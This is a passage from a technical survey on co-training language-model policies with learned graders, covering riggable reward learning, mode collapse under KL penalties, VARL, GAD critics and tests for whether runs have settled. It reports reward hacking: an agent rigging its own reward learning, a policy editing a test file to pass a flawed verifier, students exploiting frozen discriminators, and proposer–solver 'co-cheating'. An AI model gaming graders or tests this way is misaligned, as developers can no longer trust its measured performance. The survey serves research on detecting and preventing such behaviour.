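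### Reward learning that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies agents that maximise a reward function while still learning what it is. In its main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the mother always answers "banker" and the father always answers "doctor", a child who looks ahead will ask the mother. A penalty of 1 for asking her doesn't change the choice, because 9 is still more than 1, even though the penalty makes asking her worse under both goals.

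"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it expects to learn. In a small simulated world, an agent could ask its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, or it could avoid asking. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent avoided them, stayed undecided and collected the banker's money. It valued this outcome at 4.9, but under the correct goal the outcome was worth −0.1. Going straight to the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

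Co-training is riggable in this sense whenever the policy's answers affect the fitted grader. The first example with proofs is riggable, and anticipation improved the policy there, so riggability isn't always harmful. But it makes the outcome depend on which changes to the grader the policy can cause. An agent that can decide when to ask for feedback, or can influence the people who give it, has more opportunities to change the grader than a policy whose answers a developer samples and labels.

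Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what the agent would have learned if a fixed default policy had gathered the evidence. For a language model, this would mean training the grader only on answers from a fixed model. The policy could then no longer steer the grader, but the grader would also stop learning from the policy's new answers, which is the reason for updating it.

### What anticipation costs

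The computation for each step in an unrolled GAN grows in proportion to K, and the generator's gradient requires second derivatives of the discriminator's objective. For a grader with a billion weights, the full Hessian has a billion rows and columns, which is too large to store or invert. Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*, add that in reinforcement learning these derivatives are estimated from sampled behaviour, so they are noisy as well as computationally demanding.

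FPO's relaxed correction needs only one extra gradient per answer. Gauthier and colleagues checked how much accuracy this loses in the simulation with a small neural network. Their theory assumes that the grader's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction, but the loss was not strongly convex at any of the 81 points they examined during training. Even so, replacing H with the identity barely changed the direction of the correction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would be a perfect match). Whether this holds for a large grader is unknown, and the Llama runs are little help because only the grader's final layer was learning.

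Loftin and colleagues avoid second derivatives altogether. Their method, Hi-C, works in four steps:

1. Shift every one of the leader's weights slightly up or down at random.
2. Hold the shifted weights fixed while the follower adapts.
3. Measure the leader's payoff.
4. Use the payoff to estimate which direction of change is better, then update the original weights.

The method provably reaches a local Stackelberg equilibrium under the same conditions as methods that use second derivatives, provided the follower adapts fast enough. The leader doesn't need to know the follower's objective. But for a language model, each trial would require retraining the grader and would yield a single noisy number to guide billions of weights. Long answers and agent tasks make this worse, because every measurement needs many new samples. The idea may be more practical for tuning a few settings, such as the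 KL penalty coefficient β. A developer could branch the run with two values of β, let the grader adapt to each policy, and then compare the policies on trusted labels.

Earlier work had described RLHF as a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimisation problem sits inside another. In PARL, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, the outer problem is to design the reward and the inner problem is to train the policy. PARL differentiates through the policy's best response, which requires second derivatives and a strongly convex inner problem. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, pointed out that reinforcement learning objectives generally aren't convex. They instead penalised any gap between the policy and its best response, and proved that the resulting algorithm converges using only first derivatives.

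Both methods compute the gradient for a reward designer who leads. They help with choosing a reward that will produce a good policy, but they don't give the policy's own steering term. Makar-Limanov and colleagues made the policy the leader, using nested gradient updates. Gauthier and colleagues mainly added the explicit formula for the effective reward when the policy leads.

Before adopting any of these methods, a developer can measure the grader's errors on a freshly labelled batch of the policy's answers. If the errors are small, the steering term is probably small too. If they are large, a bigger grader or a longer data history is the simpler remedy to try first. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, either one largely prevented the collapse without giving the policy a new incentive to influence its grader.

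## Keep the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs

Mode collapse occurs when a generator or policy narrows to a few kinds of output. In GANs, researchers usually attribute it to the game between the two networks, and unrolling is one remedy aimed at that game. But language-model policies also collapse when their reward function is fixed, so a developer with a narrow policy has to find the cause before choosing a fix.

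### Why the best response is a single output

In the earlier GAN example, half the real photographs are of dogs and half are of cats, but the generator makes mostly dogs, so the optimal discriminator scores cats higher. If the discriminator is then no longer updated, the generator gets the highest score by making only cats, or by making only one cat photograph if that one scores higher than the rest.

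If the generator produces only cats, the retrained discriminator scores cats 0.33 and dogs 1, so the generator's best response is to produce only dogs. Each best response collapses onto one animal, and retraining the discriminator then makes the other animal score higher. Real GANs train in small steps, which soften these swings, but each step still pushes the generator toward whatever currently scores highest.

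A policy that maximises its average reward has the same best response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. If one story scores slightly higher than every other, the optimal policy writes only that story. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function prevents this.

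### What a KL penalty preserves

The table applies the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, reference probability times exp(score/β), to three outputs.

| Output | Score | Reference model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 60% | 57.2% | 9.4% | 0% |
| B | 1.0 | 30% | 28.6% | 4.7% | 0% |
| C | 1.2 | 10% | 14.2% | 85.8% | 100% |

At β = 0.5, C's lead of 0.2 multiplies its odds by exp(0.4), or about 1.5. At β = 0.05, it multiplies them by exp(4), or about 55, and C becomes the most likely output. A and C are equally likely at β = 0.11. A stays twice as likely as B at any positive β because they have the same score.

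*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses these ratios to argue that developers often set objectives that favour a narrow policy without realising it. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, an answer that scores 0.1 higher is about 10⁴³ times as likely as another with the same probability under the reference policy. When all correct answers score 1, the KL penalty doesn't raise the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one at any β.

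*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual "reverse" form averages over the policy's own samples and has a reputation for favoring a single mode. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that this reputation comes from models too simple to fit the target. They argued that a flexible model can reach the target with either direction, so the diversity of its outputs depends on how broad the target is. The table supports their argument, since the target at β = 0.05 is narrow however training reaches it.

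*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a stronger penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy, partly because valid steps that the base model rarely takes stay rare.

### How training narrows the policy further

Training can also make a policy narrower than its target. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. If p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the average reward, exact gradient training without a penalty gives

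rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂.

Suppose outcomes 1 and 2 are both correct and earn the same reward. They have the same a, so the likelier one's share of the correct answers grows as long as the policy still makes some mistakes. For example, if the policy starts with the two correct outcomes at 30% and 20% and one wrong outcome at 50%, solving the equation shows that the first outcome's share of the correct answers grows from 60% to 83% by the time the policy is 99% accurate, and to 93% at 99.9%.

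Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call collapse unavoidable even with KL regularisation, because their equation leaves out the penalty's pull back toward the reference ratio. That pull is weak when β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several small values of β, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. The ideal policy would have kept the starting model's ratio, so drift and sampling noise probably caused the collapse.

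Both papers propose changing the reward:

- **Mode anchoring** picks the most familiar answer above a quality threshold and adjusts the rewards of the other good answers so that the ideal policy makes them all equally likely. With a threshold of 1, A, B and C would each get a third.
- **Inverse probability scaling** divides each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the sampled group, which makes the target proportional to reward. A and B would each get 31% and C would get 38%.

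In the task with two numbers, many runs with mode anchoring produced both numbers almost equally often. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one. Inverse scaling found all four and cut the distance from the target distribution by about 90%.

Neither change is safe if the policy can hack the grader. A KL penalty normally helps keep unfamiliar exploits rare, but both changes weaken that protection by giving extra reward to rare answers that score well.

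### Telling the two causes apart

A narrow policy alone doesn't show that the game between policy and grader has gone wrong, because a policy can also narrow when the grader is fixed. The run in which nearly every story contained the word "galactic", for instance, used a frozen reward model.

The most useful evidence of what is causing the collapse is what happens to the policy's most frequent outputs after the grader retrains. If the reward alone is the cause, the new grader still scores those outputs at or near the top, and the policy keeps producing them. If the game between policy and grader is the cause, the new grader scores them lower, and the policy moves to another narrow set. Pooling outputs from several checkpoints helps distinguish the two cases, because the pool is much more varied than the outputs of any single checkpoint only if the policy has been moving between sets.

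A developer can check whether the interaction between the policy and the grader causes the collapse by branching the run and freezing the grader in one branch. If the policy's outputs narrow equally in both branches, the reward and the training method are enough to explain the collapse. If they narrow only in the branch where the grader keeps learning, the interaction is the cause.

The developer can also sample many answers from the reference model and weight each by exp(score/β), as in the formula for the ideal policy. If a handful of answers have nearly all the weight, the policy that maximizes the objective is itself narrow, and changing the grader's update schedule is unlikely to help.

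### How a discriminator can push back

A learning discriminator can also prevent collapse, because a feature that the policy overuses helps the discriminator identify the policy's outputs. Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone, but half of the policy's stories do. A discriminator that scores stories only by tone should give an ominous story 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and any other story 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. The policy can then raise its average score by writing fewer ominous stories.

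A grader fitted to quality labels has no such effect, so runs with one need some other source of diversity.

VARL, the method from Damani and colleagues, takes the idea that restored most of the variety in the music study and applies it to text. It multiplies a verifier's reward of 1 or 0 by D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. The discriminator usually judges selected features instead of the full output. For stories, it reads another language model's short description of the plot, characters and style.

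### Why VARL uses the plain probability

The average VARL reward equals the share of answers that pass the verifier times the average discriminator reward among those answers. With an ideal discriminator, the second factor measures how closely the passing answers match the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues compared four ways to turn the discriminator's output, D, into a reward.

| Discriminator reward | Average never negative | Bounded | Related divergence |
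|---|---|---|---|
| log(D / (1 − D)) | No | No | Reverse KL |
| −log(1 − D) | Yes | No | Half of Jensen–Shannon |
| √(D / (1 − D)) | Yes | No | Squared Hellinger |
| D | Yes | Yes | Vincze–Le Cam |

If the average reward for a passing answer were negative, passing more often would lower the policy's total reward. With an average of −0.5, for example, raising the pass rate from 50% to 60% would lower the total from −0.25 to −0.30. Unbounded rewards let a few unusual answers dominate an update. Using D itself as the reward avoids both problems, and once the policy matches the demonstrations, every passing answer earns 1/2.

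The link to a divergence assumes that the discriminator D is always optimal for the current policy. The policy's actual update treats D as fixed, so it rewards an output in proportion to D, while the gradient of the divergence would use D². Both favour outputs that the policy produces too rarely.

### VARL's results

Damani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. They don't say which model each of their starting figures describes, so the table lists the checkpoint each VARL run started from.

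| Task and measure | VARL run began from | Before | After VARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing: programs that pass all tests | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 65% |
| Stories: wins against human stories | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on human stories | 2% | 22% |
| Arithmetic with a flawed verifier: true accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 20% | 60% |

In bug fixing, reinforcement learning on test results alone reached similar accuracy to VARL, but it tended to rewrite whole programs. VARL's edits were about as small as human ones.

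The story task gives the most direct evidence about diversity. A language model labelled 200 stories from each method on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. Training on the judge's verdicts alone won slightly more comparisons than VARL, but it produced the least varied stories and the ones least like human stories on these features. More than half were ominous, compared with 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human mix, but they won only 22% of comparisons, whereas stories as good as the human ones would win half.

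In the arithmetic task, the policy could pass by editing the test file. Training on the flawed verifier alone led to hacking in over 96% of answers at all three KL penalty settings, including zero. Under VARL, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%.

Distribution matching predicts more hacking than that last figure, because 10% of the demonstrations also contained hacks. With the policy hacking only 1% of the time, an ideal discriminator that checked only for hacking would score hacks at about 0.9 and honest answers at about 0.5, which would push hacking back up. Perhaps the policy's hacks looked different from those in the demonstrations, or the discriminator was far from ideal. Either way, the result isn't a reason to worry less about bad demonstrations.

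The ablations help explain which parts of VARL matter:

- **No verifier.** The discriminator alone kept edits small and hacking rare, but it didn't improve accuracy at bug fixing and raised the story win rate only slightly. People's style was easier to learn from examples than their correctness.
- **A KL penalty instead of a discriminator.** On stories, a stronger penalty kept the policy somewhat closer to human writing but limited the gain in win rate. Even the strongest setting left the stories further from human ones than VARL did.
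- **Full stories instead of descriptions.** The discriminator relied heavily on length, and the policy's story length swung widely during training. The verifier reward was also lower.
- **Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them.** This made little difference in bug fixing but mattered a great deal in the arithmetic task. If the discriminator gives a hacked answer 0.02, the sum still pays 1.02, while the product pays 0.02.

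### When the grader's scores collapse

A grader can also lose variety by giving nearly the same score to all of the policy's answers to a prompt. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this in GAD, the distillation method from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. GAD's critic is trained to score a teacher's answer above each of the student's, using the Bradley–Terry loss, the same pairwise loss used for preference reward models.

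Let t be the teacher's score, r₁ to r_N the student's scores, and μ their mean. Cui and colleagues proved that

average of log(1 + exp(rᵢ − t)) ≥ log(1 + exp(μ − t)),

with equality only when all the student's scores are the same. For a given teacher score and student average, the loss is therefore lowest when the critic doesn't distinguish between the student's answers at all. With t = 2, for example, student scores of −1 and 1 give a loss of 0.181, while two scores of 0 give 0.127.

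The critic doesn't always collapse completely. When the teacher and the student sometimes write the same answers, the best critic has to score each answer by how often the teacher and the student write it, as Ma and colleagues' formula shows. But long answers almost never repeat exactly, so only what the critic has learned from other prompts counters the pressure toward equal scores.

GRPO learns from these differences. Dividing by the standard deviation restores their size but also magnifies the critic's errors. If the real differences shrink tenfold and the errors stay the same size, the errors have ten times as much influence on the update.

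The remedy has two parts. During critic training, a small penalty pulls the sorted scores in each group toward the spacing of a normal distribution centred on the group's mean. For a group of eight answers, the targets lie about 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 above and below the mean. Then, before the policy update, the scores are standardised and their absolute values raised to the power 1.5, keeping their signs, which makes larger differences stand out more.

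The table compares the two methods for a 3-billion-parameter student learning from GPT-5. A group counts as nearly flat if its standard deviation is less than 15% of the overall standard deviation at that step.

| | GAD | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat groups | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Median gap between the top two advantages | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Top answer stays on top after 10% noise | 79.5% | 91.3% |
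| Judge's score on held-out chat prompts | 48.4 | 50.2 |

Some of the wider gap comes directly from the power step, so the judge's score is better evidence that the remedy helps. The remedy also beat GAD for the other three students trained on the same GPT-5 data. After one pass of adversarial training, the spread penalty alone lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 47.5, the power step alone raised it to 48.9, and the two together raised it to 50.2. A second pass with the penalty alone brought the score to 49.6, so the penalty seems to help more slowly.

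Sampling more answers was no substitute. Doubling GAD's group size for a 1-billion-parameter student reduced the share of nearly flat groups only from 8.0% to 6.8% and barely changed the student's score.

Every group that stayed flat under the remedy consisted of eight identical answers. No grader can rank identical answers, so fixing these groups requires a more varied policy.

The spread penalty could become a problem late in training. When the student's answers are as good as the teacher's, the right scores may be almost equal, but the penalty still pushes the critic to spread them apart. Gradient penalties against cycling have the opposite effect and flatten the grader near equilibrium. A developer could reduce the spread penalty as the student approaches the teacher.

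### Older GAN tools on text

Between 2016 and 2018, GAN researchers developed several tools against collapse. Minibatch discrimination, from Salimans and colleagues, shows the discriminator how similar a sample is to others in its batch. PacGAN, from Lin and colleagues, gives the discriminator several samples at once and has it classify the whole group as real or generated.

Bundling makes collapse easier to detect. If 10% of human stories and 50% of the policy's are ominous, the best discriminator using only the tone of one story is right 70% of the time. Using the tones of four bundled stories raises that to 82%. The method could work on text, but most datasets have only one human answer per prompt, so the bundles would have to combine different prompts. A bundle's score also doesn't identify which answer caused the problem, which makes the policy's learning signal noisier.

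Minibatch discrimination fits GRPO more easily, because GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt. A grader could receive each answer with a measure of its similarity to the rest of the group. The grader would still need several human answers per prompt to learn how much similarity is normal.

Arora and Zhang's birthday-paradox test measures collapse but does not prevent it. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, a sample of s outputs has an even chance of containing a duplicate when N is about s(s − 1)/1.39. So if half of all 64-answer groups contain a duplicate, the policy is about as varied as one with 2,900 equally likely answers. If half of all eight-answer groups do, it is about as varied as one with 40. The test transfers well to text, provided the developer defines what counts as a duplicate. Exact matching works for short answers, but long ones need a rule for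 grouping answers that say the same thing in different words.

### Choosing a measure of diversity

Developers need to measure the whole distribution of a policy's outputs to detect collapse, because reward curves and quality scores for individual answers don't reveal it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a collapsed policy's outputs can all score well.

Different measures of diversity can move in opposite directions, so a developer who tracks only word sequences may conclude that diversity has improved when variety of meaning has fallen. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model with GRPO against a reward model. The variety of the chat model's word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. The average number of functionally different answers hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

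Entropy can also be misleading, because it falls when a policy stops making mistakes. Suppose a policy divides half its answers evenly between two correct solutions and the other half evenly among eight wrong ones. Its entropy is 3 bits. If training removes the wrong answers, entropy falls to 1 bit, though the policy still uses both solutions equally. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) therefore separates diversity among correct answers from the effect of accuracy, and proposes a KL penalty that applies only to the distribution of correct answers.

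### When diversity is worth paying for

If the goal is to match a distribution, as in imitation or story writing, a collapsed policy has failed even if every output is good, but collapse may not matter for a task with one correct answer. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that users of a translation or summarising system may want only the best output. They add that a policy with a full distribution can still express uncertainty, and that combining several samples often gives a better answer than taking the most likely one.

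Variety also helps when a system can try a problem more than once. One policy might solve every problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a first-attempt accuracy of 50%. With eight attempts per problem and a reliable checker, the first solves 99.6% of the problems and the second still solves 50%. The first is also easier to improve, because the second's groups of answers are all right or all wrong, so GRPO can't learn from them.

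In co-training, the policy's outputs also need to vary because the grader learns from them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to write wrong reasoning steps that fool a grader. If the generator repeated one kind of error, the grader would get little practice at catching others. The generator and the grader each have a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which keep every output's probability above zero at equilibrium. This guarantee is weak, because output A in the example with three outputs would still have a probability of about 1 in 80 million at β = 0.01. The grader's wrong examples come from both past and current versions of the generator, which offers more protection in practice.

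## Judge whether the run has settled and whether the grader can be reused

In ordinary training, the loss function stays the same, so developers can track progress by the loss on held-out data. In co-training, the grader that produces the reward keeps changing, so a reward of 0.6 at step 2,000 doesn't mean the same thing as 0.6 at step 1,000. A flat reward curve may mean that the policy and grader have settled, that they are improving at the same pace, or that they are cycling. A rising curve may mean that the answers are better or that the grader has become more lenient.

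GAN developers have the same problem. *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) describes the generator's and discriminator's loss curves as largely uninformative, because each network can undo the other's progress. For language models, *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that training generators and verifiers together increases the need for versioning. A developer should therefore save the grader with every saved policy and record which grader produced each reward.

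### Freeze the grader and keep training the policy

At a pure Nash equilibrium, the policy can't gain while the grader stays fixed. A developer can test this by branching the run and freezing the grader in one branch while the policy keeps training. The developer then tracks the frozen grader's score alongside a trusted measure of quality, such as human ratings or hidden tests.

| Frozen grader's score | Trusted quality | Likely meaning |
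|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | Stays flat | Pass: the policy has little left to gain from this grader |
| Rises | Rises | The run stopped early, and the grader can still improve the policy |
| Rises | Falls | Failure: the policy can hack this grader once it stops learning |

Farnia and Ozdaglar, who proved that some GANs have no pure equilibrium, ran this test on three standard kinds of image GAN. They trained each kind once on handwritten digits and once on faces, for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six experiments the generator's objective fell quickly and the images lost their quality completely, so none of the six generator-discriminator pairs had been at an equilibrium.

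Chi and colleagues also compared GAD, their adversarial distillation method, with using a frozen discriminator, but that discriminator had never trained against a changing policy. They fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers for one epoch and froze it, then trained the discriminator on the student's outputs for two epochs. When they used the frozen discriminator as the reward, the student was hacking it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. In standard GAD, where the discriminator keeps learning, they report stable training over thousands of steps and no sign of reward hacking.

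Farnia and Ozdaglar's design shows that co-trained pairs hadn't reached an equilibrium by the end of training, while Chi and colleagues' shows that a grader fitted to one fixed policy can fail soon after the policy starts to change. To find out whether GAD itself had settled, one would have to freeze the co-trained discriminator at the end of training and keep training the student.

A policy can also pass the test for trivial reasons. If the learning rate has decayed almost to zero, the policy will barely move whatever the grader rewards, so the branch should use a rate from the middle of the run. The branch also has to be long enough, since Chi and colleagues would have seen much less of the problem if they had stopped after 100 steps. A control branch, in which the grader keeps learning for the same number of steps, shows how much the policy would have changed anyway.

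### Measure what each player could still gain

The freezing test covers only the policy, but the grader may also have room to improve. The *duality gap* combines both. For a value V that the generator lowers and the discriminator raises, it is

gap(G, D) = max over D′ of V(G, D′) − min over G′ of V(G′, D).

The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In the example with a generator that makes 90% dogs and 10% cats, suppose the discriminator is already optimal, so it can't raise V above −1.183. The generator could lower V to −2.398 by making only cats, so the gap is about 1.2.

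Grnarova and colleagues proved that if both networks have unlimited capacity, the gap is at least as large as a measure of how far the generator is from the data. With V as defined in the 2014 GAN paper, that measure is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or 0.203 here. The rest of the gap comes from the generator's incentive to switch to cats, which would make its images less like the data.

Estimating the gap involves copying each network, training the copy for a fixed number of steps against its frozen opponent, and measuring the result. The original training, the copies' training and the final measurement each use separate data, since a copy could otherwise appear to gain by memorising examples. On three toy datasets, stable runs ended with gaps between 0.03 and 0.14, and unstable runs with gaps between 1.2 and 13. In another run, where the generator had settled on a single digit, the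 gap stayed flat but well above zero, so a developer should look at its level as well as its trend. The gap also tracked likelihood-based measures of quality for SeqGAN, an early GAN for text.

When a grader is fitted to quality labels, a developer can measure how much reward the policy gains while the grader is frozen and how much prediction error the grader removes while the policy is frozen. These two gains have different units, so the developer can report them separately but shouldn't add them.

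The estimate can be close to zero when the true gap isn't. In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) point out that a copy trained by gradient descent won't move from a point where its gradient is zero, even if it could gain by moving away. The earlier Wasserstein example has such a point at a shift of zero. They fix this by adding a little random noise to the copy's weights before training it. A language-model policy can get stuck similarly under GRPO if all its answers to a prompt are identical. Sampling at a higher temperature in the test branch may get it unstuck.

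In a game with no pure equilibrium, the gap can't reach zero. In that Wasserstein example, a shift of 3 would lower the value from 0.80 to −1.40, so even the best available generator has a gap of at least 2.20. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) notes that Sidheekh and colleagues later extended the measure to a proximal duality gap, which lets the discriminator respond to the generator's move.

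A developer who only wants to keep the policy can use just the first half of the formula, which is the value after the discriminator has responded fully. Grnarova and colleagues compared this value and the full gap with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of image quality, for four GAN variants. The correlations for the first half were between 0.85 and 0.94. The correlations for the full gap were similar for three variants but only 0.32 for the one without regularisation.

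One way to test a policy that imitates demonstrations is to freeze it, train a new discriminator to tell its answers from the demonstrations, and measure the discriminator's accuracy on held-out examples of both. The policy passes if accuracy is near 50%, provided the discriminator is strong enough to find differences that exist.

### Score saved policies with saved graders

Training new opponents takes a lot of computation for language models. Grnarova and colleagues also tried a version that takes less computation, which picks the toughest opponent from networks saved during the run. Using both earlier and later networks generally worked better than using earlier ones alone. Sidheekh and colleagues object that the toughest possible opponent may never have appeared during training, so using saved networks tends to underestimate the gap. A large value is good evidence that the run hasn't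 settled, but a small value is weak evidence that it has.

The full table of results is more informative than a single number. Suppose a developer saves three policies and three graders, and measures how often each grader prefers each policy's answer to a fixed expert answer. In a run that is making progress, the table might look like this:

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy 1** | 40% | 20% | 10% |
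| **Policy 2** | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| **Policy 3** | 75% | 60% | 40% |

Each policy does better than the one before it against every grader, and each grader is harder to fool than the one before it. In a run that is cycling, the table might look like this instead:

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy 1** | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| **Policy 2** | 75% | 40% | 10% |
| **Policy 3** | 10% | 75% | 40% |

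All three policies now have the same average, about 42%. The newest grader fails to catch the oldest policy, but the oldest grader catches the newest policy.

The reward curve would be a flat 40% in both runs, because training only pairs a policy with the grader from the same time. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints doesn't distinguish the runs either, because in both tables each new policy beats the previous grader and each new grader catches the previous policy. Only the matches between checkpoints 1 and 3 show the cycle.

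Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, made a table of this kind from 20 generators and 20 discriminators saved during one run on photographs of house numbers. Each generator's average success rate tracked a separate measure of image quality. They also found that a rating system like those used in chess could rank the generators without the matches between distant checkpoints. Skipping those matches saves computation when a run is known to be improving, but it would be a mistake when looking for cycles.

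The prompts must also stay the same across the table. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) tests saved versions of a model that searches for evidence with saved versions of a model that answers from it. Each test used only the questions for which the searcher had found correct evidence, so the questions differed between searchers. The answering model was less accurate with later searchers, probably because they had also succeeded on harder questions, which lowered the average. On the questions for which every searcher had succeeded, later searchers' evidence was no worse.

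### Stable runs that are not at an equilibrium

A run can fail the freezing test and still be stable as long as both players keep learning. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Berard, Gidel and colleagues trained GANs with two common losses on a toy dataset, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. At the best checkpoint from each run, they measured the curvature of each player's loss and the stability of the two players' combined updates.

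Most of these checkpoints were stable, meaning that joint training would pull the networks back after a small disturbance. But the generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss, not a minimum, so it could still lower that loss by moving in certain directions. The images were good anyway, and Berard and colleagues question whether a GAN needs to reach a Nash equilibrium.

They compare the situation to a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball would roll off a stationary saddle, but if the saddle turns quickly enough, the side the ball is rolling down rises and pushes it back. In a GAN, the generator starts to move in a direction that lowers its loss, but the discriminator responds so that moving in that direction raises the loss instead. The earlier game −x² + 5xy − y² works the same way.

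Failing the freezing test therefore doesn't mean the policy is bad. If quality collapses in the frozen branch but holds steady in the control branch, the policy from before the branch may still be usable, but the grader isn't safe to use as a fixed reward because its usefulness depended on continued updates.

### Check quality outside the loop

None of these tests can show that a stable policy is a good one, because the policy and the grader may share the same mistakes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, found shared mistakes of this kind in a system that trains search agents without human labels. A "proposer" reads documents and writes questions with answers, and a "solver" trains on them, with the proposer's answers serving as the grader. The proposer earns reward when the solver matches its answer on some, but not all, of five attempts.

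After training, Chen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check the saved questions and answers against the source documents, so its verdicts never influenced training. They measured *false agreement*, the share of comparisons in which the proposer and solver gave the same wrong answer. Over three rounds, false agreement rose from 0.4% to 6.1% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.3% to 8.8% in a 9-billion-parameter model, while the training reward also improved. They call this "co-cheating" but don't suggest that the models coordinate on purpose.

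The proposed remedy, CrossFit, splits the documents into two halves. Two extra solvers each train on questions from one half and score the proposer's questions from the other. The main solver still trains on questions from both halves.

| After three rounds | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement, ordinary loop | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| False agreement, CrossFit | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Benchmark accuracy, ordinary loop | 40.0% | 42.8% |
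| Benchmark accuracy, CrossFit | 48.8% | 51.2% |

When the extra solver trained on questions from the same documents it was scoring, false agreement stayed at 6.4% and 8.7%. An outside measure needs independent data as well as a separate model, because a separate model can learn from the same wrong labels.

The check also has to cover the training data. The ordinary loop raised benchmark accuracy by 1.6 and 1.9 points over the starting models, so a developer who watched only the benchmarks would have seen modest progress and missed the growing errors in the data. The audit is limited because it relies on one language model's reading of the documents.

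A run passes this check if independently measured quality rises or holds steady as the reward rises, and fails if quality drops. Small changes are weak evidence because a win rate near 50% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

An outside measure becomes less independent once developers use it to make choices. Chi and colleagues scored their students with GPT-4o, but they also used that score to choose which checkpoint to report, after excluding checkpoints whose answers were too long or too short. Their human evaluation is therefore a useful second check. In almost all comparisons, annotators preferred the GAD student in more than half of the cases and its rival in fewer than 30%.

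### Why a perfect GAN leaves a useless discriminator

Developers of language models often want to keep the grader after training to train another policy or to choose among several answers. A discriminator from the ideal GAN equilibrium is useless for this because it outputs 1/2 for every input.

In practice, a discriminator may still recognise outputs unlike anything in the data. Grnarova and colleagues trained a GAN to reproduce eight clusters of points. At equilibrium, its discriminator gave points in the clusters a 0.5 probability of being real and points elsewhere a probability of 0, so it could reject bad samples but not rank good ones. The equilibrium does not guarantee that a discriminator can reject bad samples, because neither the real data nor the generator supplies examples of them.

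Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that discriminators saved after the generator had mastered a simple distribution, at about 8,000 updates, no longer gave useful judgements, even of older and worse generators. Discriminators trained against ten past generators still did. A developer who plans to reuse a grader of this kind should therefore train it on stored answers from earlier policies, or save a copy before the policy catches up with the demonstrations.

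If the policy never matches the demonstrations, the grader's scores won't be flat, but they can still mislead a new policy. If the discriminator in the Wasserstein example were frozen, it would push a new generator outward without limit.

Discriminators can also be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. When Olsson and colleagues covered much or all of an image with black rectangles, their discriminators penalised it only slightly more than a lightened image.

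A grader fitted to quality labels, by contrast, stays informative as the policy improves. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains one model to solve problems and verify solutions, using labels based on majority votes. The verification skill carried over to problems outside the training distribution for all three base models tested. This supports using such a verifier to check ordinary answers, but it is weaker evidence for using it as a reward, since training would push a new policy toward answers that the verifier wrongly accepts.

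### Evidence on graders used frozen

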